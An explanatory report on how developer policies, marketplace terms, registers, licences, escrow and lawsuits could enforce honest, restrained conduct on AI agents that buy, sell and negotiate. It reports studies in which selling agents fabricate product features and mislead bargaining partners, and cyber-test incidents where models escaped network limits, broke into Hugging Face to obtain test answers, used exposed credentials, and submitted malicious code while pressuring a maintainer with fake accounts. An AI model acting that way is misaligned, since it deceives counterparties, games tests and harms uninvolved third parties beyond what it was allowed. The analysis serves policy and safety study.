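# Licensing, certification and platform rules for enforcing conduct norms on AI agents

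## What makes a norm of conduct binding on an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through tools, websites or messages, rather than only answering questions. People and firms use agents to buy, sell, negotiate, post and log in on their behalf. Because each agent works for one side, it can often benefit that side by treating others badly. A cooperative norm is a rule of conduct that protects those others, for instance by forbidding agents from making false statements to a trading partner or overusing a shared website. In practice, a norm is binding when the losses from breaking it exceed the gains. The main ways available to achieve this are developers' policies, platform rules, registers, certificates and licences.

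AI agents already trade with each other on a small scale. For one week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, and no human intervened once negotiations began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and says that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

Suppose a small firm sells a jacket through an online marketplace and has an AI agent write the listing. The jacket and a rival's both keep off only light rain, but the agent describes the firm's as "fully waterproof". A shopper's agent compares the two listings and buys the firm's jacket. The firm is the user, the party on whose behalf the agent acts (the principal, in legal terms). The operator deploys and runs the agent. Here that is the firm itself, but it could be a company that runs selling agents for hundreds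 of shops. The developer trained the model or offers the agent as a product. The shopper and the shopper's agent are the counterparty, and the marketplace is the platform, whose owner can admit or exclude agents.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated this kind of market using the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Selling agents saw some of a product's true features and their rivals' listings, then wrote their own. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were unsupported by the product record, even though they had been told to be honest. When four language models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and one padded with invented features, three chose the padded one at least 95 per cent of the time. The fourth still chose it 80 per cent of the time when it contained only one invented feature.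 All four models were small or already dated by 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones.

False claims do not always benefit the agent that makes them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had newer models haggle over groceries, giving the seller a private minimum price and the buyer a private maximum. In one exchange, a seller with a minimum of $1.29 offered $1.95 and called it a "fair price". Sellers who knew both limits routinely misled buyers but did not benefit, getting only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, the gap between the two limits. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller did worse, making a false claim about its cost, which was 22.4, then rejecting an offer of 26 and losing the sale.

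### Why voluntary norms erode

The effect of selecting agents for their results matters more than whether an untrained agent happens to profit from a falsehood. Suppose two shops split a market evenly while both list honestly. If one starts to pad its listings, it takes most of the sales, and the other must either accept the loss or do the same. Once both pad, they split the market as before and only the buyers are worse off. This can happen without anyone deciding to cheat, as long as users switch to whichever agent sells more or developers tune their agents on sales figures. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, fabrication was negligible among merchants with a distinctive product and rose sharply where several sold the same thing.

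Miceli-Barone and colleagues tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, using its own bargaining profit as the reward. As a seller, it raised prices by 35 to 47 per cent of the surplus, and in one version the average buyer paid more than its own limit. The model's honesty score also fell by as much as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, though the training did not reward deception as such. When the researchers trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals and their combined gains shrank. Hadfield and Koh (2025) had raised this possibility on theoretical grounds in *An Economy of AI Agents*. If users can choose their agents' preferences freely, they may choose increasingly tough bargainers until deals that would have helped both sides fall through.

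The best-known evidence for the erosion comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou had two small open models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models had explicit instructions throughout to stay truthful. A simulated audience of language models, each playing a person with a short biography, picked the versions it preferred. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the winning versions. The other, text feedback, also used the audience's written reactions. Automated checks then looked for false or harmful content in the output.

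| Task | Model and training | Gain in win rate (points) | Change in deception (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | misrepresentation +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | misrepresentation +57.1% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | disinformation +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | disinformation +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | disinformation −28.9% |

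The two columns use different units, which makes the rise in misrepresentation look larger relative to the sales gain than it is. A 14 per cent rise means that the share of misleading pitches went from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Even that rise is uncertain, because the trained and untrained models scored exactly the same in two of the three runs. The paper's abstract also pairs the 14 per cent with a sales gain of 6.3 per cent, which belongs to the other training method. A second simulated audience, described by traits such as age and income, gives firmer evidence of misrepresentation in sales, with Llama's misleading pitches rising from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent. Election disinformation showed no average rise with that audience. The sales gain itself seems real, since human raters preferred the trained model's pitches by a similar margin, 6.2 per cent. Overall, the experiments provide decent evidence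 that competition increases misrepresentation in selling, but weak evidence of how much misrepresentation accompanies a given gain in sales.

Agents can drift the same way without any retraining. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for a client's contract, then reviewed the session and rewrote their own instructions once. GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Because that share was already high, the extra deception is unlikely to explain all of the increase in wins. Agents that reviewed their play with honesty as the goal could also win, in one case every contest. But they made more false claims in fewer turns, and their strategies transferred less well to new contracts.

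### What a binding rule needs

If competition erodes good intentions, a norm must be enforceable to be binding. That requires at least an identifiable subject, a stated norm, a way to detect breaches, a sanction severe enough to matter, and someone able to impose it. If any one of these is missing, the others have little effect.

It is harder to identify who is bound by a norm when an AI agent acts than when a person does. An agent owns nothing, and its operator can delete it and start a copy, so someone with assets has to be responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented for humans as well. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax people, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Agents have no equivalent legal identity. One remedy would tie every agent that enters a transaction to a person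 or firm responsible for everything it does. But few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an agent told to "go make $1 million" could do many things its user did not foresee. The alternative is to make the agent a legal person with its own assets, which a court could seize.

"Deal fairly" is too vague to be the stated norm, because reasonable people disagree about what it covers. In describing a watch case, one of the models that El and Zou trained wrote of "high-quality materials", and another specified silicone, which the product description did not mention. A rule against unsupported statements of fact would prohibit the silicone claim but allow the vaguer phrase. It would probably also allow the "fair price" of $1.95, since most hagglers expect the other side to hide its limit. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which statements to prohibit,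 and a rule that protects counterparties will sometimes lose the user a sale. The rule should also apply to what the agent states, not to what it intends. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat words like "lying" as metaphors when they apply them to models, but an enforcer can establish that a jacket leaks without deciding whether a model can literally lie.

Someone also has to notice when an agent breaks a norm. A marketplace rarely handles the goods, so it depends on complaints, but some complaints are mistaken and many victims never complain. In Anthropic's office market, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices (the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker), yet they rated their deals as just as fair as everyone else did. Nobody had cheated them, but a person who cannot tell a poor deal from a good one is unlikely to report a dishonest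 one.

### When a breach pays

Detection and sanction work together, and a simple condition captures how. Let g be what the operator gains from a breach, p the chance that the enforcer detects it, and s what the operator loses if that happens. The breach pays when

g > p × s.

Suppose a false claim earns an operator 200, the chance of detection is 5 per cent, and the sanction is 1,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, a quarter of the gain. To deter the breach, the sanction must reach 200 / 0.05 = 4,000, which is what an operator earns from the 20 false claims it makes, on average, for each one the enforcer catches. The enforcer could instead keep the sanction at 1,000 and raise the chance of detection to 20 per cent. That may well be harder when an agent closes thousands of small deals a day with little human attention to any of them.

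Enforcers make mistakes, which raise the sanction needed to deter lying. Suppose an honest sale also carries a 1 per cent chance of the same penalty. At s = 4,000, the expected penalty is 40 for an honest sale and 200 for a dishonest one, so lying adds only 160 to the expected penalty but gains the seller 200. The sanction has to reach 200 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 5,000. If honest and dishonest sellers become equally likely to incur it, no sanction is large enough. Yang and colleagues reached this limit in their simulation, where the penalty failed only when complaints about liars were barely distinguishable from background noise. They also found that a strong flat penalty for every complaint left honest sellers with 91 per cent of their sales, while a version that forgave the normal background level of complaints left them with all of them.

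The penalty s can also differ from the one the enforcer announces. A bad rating does little harm to a seller who is about to leave, and Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers' negative feedback rises by 44 per cent before they exit (cited in Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*). If a banned seller can return under a new identity, the ban penalizes it only by the expense of getting one. Buyers may also look less closely at what trusted sellers claim. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of this effect rather than measuring it, and on their assumptions the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation has to be about 4.6 times the penalty for one with none.

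A deposit gets round part of this. Lei and colleagues built a market in which a seller could attach a warrant to a listing, backed by money in escrow. The seller's profit on an item was

price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − escrow, if a buyer's challenge succeeds.

Here g is the cost that the seller saves by shipping the cheap version at the full price, s is the escrow, and p is the chance that a cheating seller is caught, which equals the chance that the buyer challenges because a challenge always reveals the truth. A buyer who wins the challenge receives the escrow minus a fixed fee, which gives buyers a reason to challenge. Agents in this market exploited the system when it relied on ratings alone, and deceived less once escrow was at stake. Welfare in the market also stayed higher and steadier with escrow when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure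 to cheat. Escrow appeals to an enforcer because the enforcer already holds the money and need not pursue anyone for it. But the warrant was optional, so it disciplines only sellers whose customers insist on one.

The condition applies to someone who calculates, which an AI agent may not do. In the listing experiments, the reputation penalty alone barely changed what the selling agents wrote. Fabrication fell only when a short note, shown after an agent's score had dropped, prompted it to reconsider what might have hurt its reputation and sales. The two worst offenders cut their fabrication rates by about 0.6 when they had a memory of that lesson. A sanction therefore has to reach a person or firm that will reconfigure the agent, usually the operator.

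### Who enforces

Licensing, certification and platform rules differ mainly in who can impose the sanction. A licence permits an activity that is otherwise forbidden, and it can be revoked for misconduct. A public authority, or a body it backs, enforces the licence, and an operator who loses it must stop the activity or break the law. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure may need something like the occupational licences of human professionals.

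Certification is a third party's statement that an agent or its provider met a published standard at the time of the assessment. The certifier can withdraw the certificate, but this is a penalty only where platforms or customers require one. Registration records an agent or its provider in a list that links it to a responsible person, and by itself sets no standard of conduct. A registrar can remove an entry, but courts, platforms and trading partners impose most of the penalties, using the list to identify whom they are dealing with.

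Platform terms are the conditions under which a website or marketplace admits agents. The owner enforces them by blocking the agent, closing the account or keeping a deposit. A usage policy is a developer's contractual rules for how its models and agents may be used, and the developer enforces it by cutting off access. The developer has more direct control over the agent's behaviour than any other enforcer because it can train the rule into the model. But it also earns its money from the operators it would have to cut off.

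## Can a developer's usage policy govern how its agents treat others?

A developer writes its usage policy for its customers, who accept it when they sign up. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, make the company's usage policies part of its contract with each business customer. A firm that uses an agent to sell a jacket has therefore promised the agent's developer that it will not use the agent to deceive people. The shopper is not a party to that contract and would ordinarily have no claim under it. A usage policy protects counterparties only if the developer has written their interests into it and will enforce it, usually against a paying customer.

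### What the policies forbid and what they leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit fraud and deception. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents, is more specific. It covers fake reviews, deceptive products, predatory lending, and networks of websites that pose as unaffiliated sources to influence AI systems' answers. Such a network could mislead a shopper's agent that looks for independent opinions of the jacket. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and shorter, and it describes much of the misuse as generating or distributing content, which fits a chatbot better than an agent that places orders and logs in to accounts.

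| Conduct towards others | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Prohibited | Prohibited, including posing as a human | Prohibited for individuals, if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| Disclosing that an agent is an AI | No general duty | Required of consumer-facing agents that talk to outside users | No general duty, but no false claims that content is solely human-made |
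| Breaking into others' systems | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibits content that facilitates harm to others' services |
| Breaking other platforms' terms | No clause | Prohibited | No clause |
| Bargaining | General ban on deceit only | General ban on deceit only | General ban on deceit only |

Anthropic's ban on circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" reaches furthest, because it makes following every website's rules a condition of Anthropic's own contract. If a marketplace allows each seller one account and a customer's Claude agent opens five, the customer has broken its agreement with Anthropic as well as the marketplace's terms. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) adds examples specific to agents, barring customers from using them to manipulate online polls, make unauthorised payments, or enter another person's account with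 stored credentials without authorisation.

The general bans on deceit prohibit a selling agent from falsely calling an item "fully waterproof" or inventing a rival bidder. They are much less clear on whether it may keep quiet about a broken zip, or call a price fair when it would accept far less. An operator cannot tell from the policies, and the developer would have to decide after the fact. Developers have some reason to leave this vague. A rule that made agents reveal their price limits would cost users money in negotiations, and a developer that adopted it alone would sell a worse negotiator than its competitors.

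None of the three policies requires restraint in using a shared resource, unless the use amounts to disruption. Anthropic tells customers not to overwhelm servers with traffic "to disrupt services", which describes an attack. Suppose 10,000 shoppers each have an agent check a small shop's stock every ten seconds. Each agent sends only six requests a minute and nobody means any harm, but the shop receives 1,000 requests a second and its website may fail. Google's wording on interference with others' services does not mention intent, so it might cover this, though it is hard to say which of the 10,000 customers broke the rule. If all the agents came from one developer, that developer could set a common limit for them, but none of the three policies includes one.

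### From training to account bans

A developer can enforce some of its rules before any customer breaks them by training the model to refuse. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which the company's model refused to write personal attacks for the operators. Training reaches every customer's agent at once and does not depend on anyone noticing a breach. But a model can refuse a request only if it recognises that the request breaks a rule. An instruction to "make the listing more persuasive" for a jacket looks the same whether or not the jacket is waterproof. The selling agents in Yang and colleagues' simulation also invented features despite instructions to be honest. Nor does a refusal stop people from carrying on without the model. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) includes an operation that apparently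 went ahead without the company's model.

The next layer is automatic screening. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, software scans the use of its Gemini models for breaches, and staff look more closely at projects that repeatedly seem suspicious. Google's examples are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, which a classifier can often recognise from the text alone. But to identify a false product claim, someone has to compare it with the product. Anthropic also blocks some outputs in real time, and it tells customers that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

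OpenAI once ran something close to a small private licensing scheme. Until October 2022, developers building on its models had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and until November 2022 they had to register them. The company then switched to automated and manual monitoring, three weeks before it released ChatGPT. It still requires prior approval for businesses that resell direct access to its models, and for uses in national security, law enforcement and intelligence.

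When screening turns up a suspected breach, Anthropic may warn the customer, slow, limit or suspend its access, or close the account. OpenAI's customers can lose access or face other penalties, and can appeal. None of the three policies provides for paying the person the agent deceived. The sanction s in the previous section's condition is whatever the customer loses when it loses access, which may be little if it can move to another developer or an open-weight model.

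Banned customers also come back. Anthropic forbids them to return through a new account or someone else's, but it has to recognise them to enforce this. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the company disrupted an operation with likely links to Iran in August 2024 and had to ban it again by the following June. The Russian operation in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) returned as well, and its operators also tried to use other companies' tools to make videos. These cases show that OpenAI could recognise a repeat offender at least sometimes, but that the first ban had not ended either operation.

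Developers publish some of what they find, which lets others act against misuse that a ban can't stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic says it also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't show how often ordinary customers use agents to cheat. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, a former US intelligence official argues that AI companies should make such reporting routine, as social media companies did.

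### What a ban stopped in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of accounts it traced to Russia and Iran. The people behind them used ChatGPT as an assistant and, as far as the reports show, did not deploy autonomous agents. The case is still a good test of account bans as an enforcement method, because OpenAI would ban an agent operator's account in the same way.

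The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, interviewed experts and wrote reports. The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI rated the campaign at the second-highest level on a scale of impact, higher than any other operation it had reported.

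The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, but the likes, views and replies these got were mostly in single or double digits.

The bans cut the operators off from those ChatGPT accounts, and the announcement gave others information they could act on. Middle East Monitor, which had published some of the articles, said it was reviewing how it handles submissions. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) noted that one invented journalist's accounts on X and Instagram appeared to be suspended, though it is not clear whether OpenAI's findings prompted this.

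Much of the operation was beyond OpenAI's control. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dated from July 2025, so the fake journalists had been publishing for about 15 months by the time of the announcement. The US broadcaster NPR reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that posts by one of them were still on Daily Kos afterwards, even though the site's community rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not". The think tank's staff had written most of its content themselves, so it could presumably continue without ChatGPT. OpenAI did not identify the ultimate operators or disclose how many accounts it had closed.

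The operators of the Russian campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. These reports described the campaign in detail, which is how OpenAI learned about it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". A merchant whose agent pads its listings has no reason to write an account of the deception, so the chance of detection p is probably much lower for ordinary commercial dishonesty than these cases might suggest.

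### The developer's view and its interests

In the jacket example, the developer could see the firm's instructions and the finished listing, but not the jacket, the rain or the request for a refund. The marketplace would receive the complaint, but might not know which model wrote the listing. A firm that uses several developers' models for different steps splits the evidence further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who moved between models in this way, so that each company saw only part of their work.

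Victims could fill some of this gap by complaining to the developer, but they often do not know which developer it is. Anthropic's disclosure rule does not help them, because it requires an agent to say that it is an AI but not to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. Even knowing the account would not always identify the offender. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so banning the account would have harmed one of their victims.

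The developer also has a commercial reason to be lenient. Suppose a business runs selling agents for hundreds of shops and pays the developer 50,000 a month. Closing its account would cost the developer 600,000 a year, while buyers would bear most of the harm from leaving it open. The developer would share in that harm only if the business's conduct damaged the developer's reputation or attracted a regulator.

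This doesn't prove that developers go easy on large customers, since a company with many customers can afford to lose one, and a scandal could cost it more. But the policies seem to reflect the developer's interests. OpenAI gives deceit and fraud one line but devotes a whole section to customers who use its outputs to train competing models. That section even covers the labels, scores and rankings they might collect. The developers can also relax their rules without consulting the people those rules protect. OpenAI grants exceptions to chosen partners, Anthropic can adjust its restrictions for government customers, and Google allows exceptions where it finds that public benefits substantially outweigh the harm.

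Contracts make the customer responsible for the agent's conduct. Anthropic requires users to ensure that their agents comply with its policy, including when the agents use tools, browsers and connected systems. Under its consumer terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under the account. There is a good case for this, since the customer writes the instructions and decides which accounts the agent can use. But the customer did not train the model and may be unable to predict what it will do. The contract also binds only the developer and the customer. Whether an injured third party can recover money from either depends on the courts and on whether legislators pass the bills some have proposed on operator liability.

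### When the model breaks the norm

In July 2026, OpenAI was developer, operator and user at once when it tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and switched off the classifiers that block it in released products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but the models pursued the goal they had been given at its expense. OpenAI's explanation is that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

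Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could work out what the intruder had done but not who was behind it, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

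OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers from breaching other people's systems, but this incident involved no customer whom the company could ban. It instead deactivated the unreleased model and tightened the controls on its test infrastructure, which slowed its research somewhat. It also reported the software flaw that the models had used to reach the internet, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI's review also found a few cases in which models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. The company said it would notify the owners of those services.

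The second case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

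If an ordinary customer had run that agent, Anthropic's terms would have made the customer responsible for conduct it had not requested and perhaps had not foreseen. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards, so neither incident shows how often released products behave like this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted that the institute said its conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. The institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its tests.

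Anthropic had already been investigating four incidents in other cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The review did not cover the transcripts from the UK incident, but the company said it planned to assess them.

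## Can websites and marketplaces enforce their terms against visiting agents?

A marketplace sees complaints and refunds that a developer misses, and it can block an agent no matter which company trained the model. But it first has to know that a visitor is an agent, which operators often have a reason to hide. Amazon has been trying for a year in the US courts to keep one company's agent out of its store. The results so far suggest that platforms can enforce their terms more easily against the people who use agents than against the companies that make them.

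### What Amazon and eBay require

Amazon has separate agent rules for shoppers and sellers. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), which bind shoppers, define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else. An agent must give its name in every request it sends, in the user-agent string, the short text that identifies a browser or program to a website. An agent called JacketFinder would have to send "Agent/JacketFinder". Agents may not imitate the pace of human typing, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, or get around any other block. If asked on the site whether it is a human or a computer, an agent must answer truthfully. Amazon can restrict any agent at its sole discretion, and an agent must stay away once Amazon has asked it to. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026) recorded the same wording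 in July 2026.

Sellers have had similar duties since 4 March 2026. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced that AI agents must identify themselves as automated systems, comply with a new Agent Policy, and stop using Amazon's services on request. Sellers accepted the change by continuing to sell. Several asked on Amazon's forum what the change covered. One worried that "automated software" might include the program they used to collect pending orders and send back tracking numbers. Another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon for sellers, and a third reported that the link to the Agent Policy led to the wrong page.

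eBay's ban is older than it looks. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets the old and new clauses side by side, and the old one already prohibited robots, scrapers and other automated access without eBay's permission. The version in force since 20 February 2026 spells out that this includes "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

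Under the companies' written terms, Amazon allows agents that identify themselves into its store until it objects, while eBay requires agents to get its permission first. eBay has given permission in a few cases. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* reports that eBay was a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator agent in early 2025. eBay also publishes a file of instructions for automated visitors on its site. CX Network found that the instructions for shopping-cart pages disallow every agent except Google's shopping bot. The file is only a notice, so an agent can ignore it.

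These clauses regulate access more than conduct. Amazon's terms for shoppers' agents require honesty only about whether the visitor is a computer. A selling agent could identify itself in every request and still describe a leaky jacket as waterproof. To deal with false listings, a marketplace relies on its general rules for sellers, which apply whether a person or an agent writes the listing. Under a version of the seller agreement that predates the agent clause, Amazon can immediately suspend an account for deceptive activity and permanently withhold the money it owes the seller. It can also demand a security payment that the seller may forfeit by breaking the rules. Amazon collects each seller's legal name, address and bank details, which makes it harder for a suspended seller to return under another identity.

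For an established shop, then, the sanction s can be far larger than losing access to one developer's model. Shoppers have much less to lose, because Amazon holds no sales income for them. The most it can easily do is cancel their orders or close their accounts.

### What a platform has to prove

A platform can enforce its terms against a visiting agent by blocking it, suing for breach of contract, or suing under laws against unauthorised computer access.

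| Tool | What the platform must establish | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Technical blocking | Nothing in court, but it must recognise the agent | Any agent it recognises |
| Contract | The defendant accepted the terms, broke them and usually caused a loss | Mainly account holders |
| Computer-access law | The defendant entered the platform's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss | Anyone, including a developer with no contract |

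A filter on the user-agent string easily blocks agents that identify themselves accurately. But an agent can put any text in that string, and one that claims to be Chrome passes the filter. The platform then has to rely on other signs, such as click speed or network address, and if it judges these too strictly, it blocks human customers too. Cryptographically signed identification would make an identity harder to fake, but agents could still decline to identify themselves.

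A contract claim is easiest against the customer, who accepted the terms when opening an account. The agent's developer may never have accepted them. Amazon tries to cover developers by applying its agent rules to anyone who allows or enables an agent's use of its services, but a contract doesn't ordinarily bind a company that never agreed to it. The loss is also hard to prove. If a shopper's agent buys a jacket at full price, Amazon has made a sale, though it may have lost a little advertising income because the agent ignored the sponsored listings. The loss from one shopper is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit, and few shops want to sue their own customers.

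Computer-access law avoids both problems, which explains its appeal. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in the 1980s to deal with hacking. To sue under the section that Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation or beyond it,
3. thereby obtained information,
4. from a "protected computer", a term that covers practically any website's servers, and
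5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

California has a similar statute. Neither statute requires the defendant to have accepted any terms, so a platform can sue the developer rather than thousands of customers. But both are also criminal laws, and courts hesitate to interpret them broadly.

### How Amazon's case against Perplexity began

In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser much like Google Chrome but with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on the user's behalf. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon had already contacted Perplexity in November 2024 about an earlier feature that bought goods for subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. Amazon says Perplexity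 broke that promise with Comet.

Suppose a shopper logs in to Amazon with Comet and asks the Assistant for a waterproof jacket. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page of results from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next instruction, such as to open the second result. The browser then requests that page from Amazon, and this repeats until the jacket is in the basket. Perplexity's servers guide the steps, but every request reaches Amazon from the shopper's computer and account.

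The user-agent string from Perplexity's Comet browser did not show that an agent was at work. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the agent by passing Comet off as Chrome. Amazon had asked Perplexity in August to follow its agent rules, and set up a technical block when Perplexity refused. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the block failed to keep Comet out. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the California statute. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Amazon's complaint: "that Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick makes it no less unlawful". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying".

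In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still running, though she called it a close question. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating or using accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a shopper who gives an agent a password does not also give it the right to use the store. The judge also counted the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet towards the $5,000 loss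 requirement, so a platform could meet that requirement largely through its own efforts to keep an agent out.

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Its decision depends almost entirely on the first item in the list above, whether Perplexity "accessed" Amazon's computers at all.

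Amazon argued that the actions the Assistant takes on its own initiative count as Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store.

The judges noted that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. They considered the Assistant a tool, so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions back did not, by themselves, amount to entry. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

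Earlier cases gave less guidance than either side hoped. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had held a company liable for continuing to cause promotional messages on Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the promotion. That conduct seems similar to Comet's, but the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether Power had permission. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a lower court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. The panel also found this an imperfect match, since the extension collected data passively and the Assistant appears to do more.

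The judges were also cautious because, if Perplexity committed an offence by entering Amazon's store, a customer who used Comet might be guilty of helping. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. Courts also resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

This test is rather formal, since Perplexity's servers help determine which button to press, and it makes little difference to Amazon whether they press it directly or through a customer's laptop. But Amazon's proposed alternative was worse in one respect, because it would have let a website's owner turn a customer's choice of software into a possible crime.

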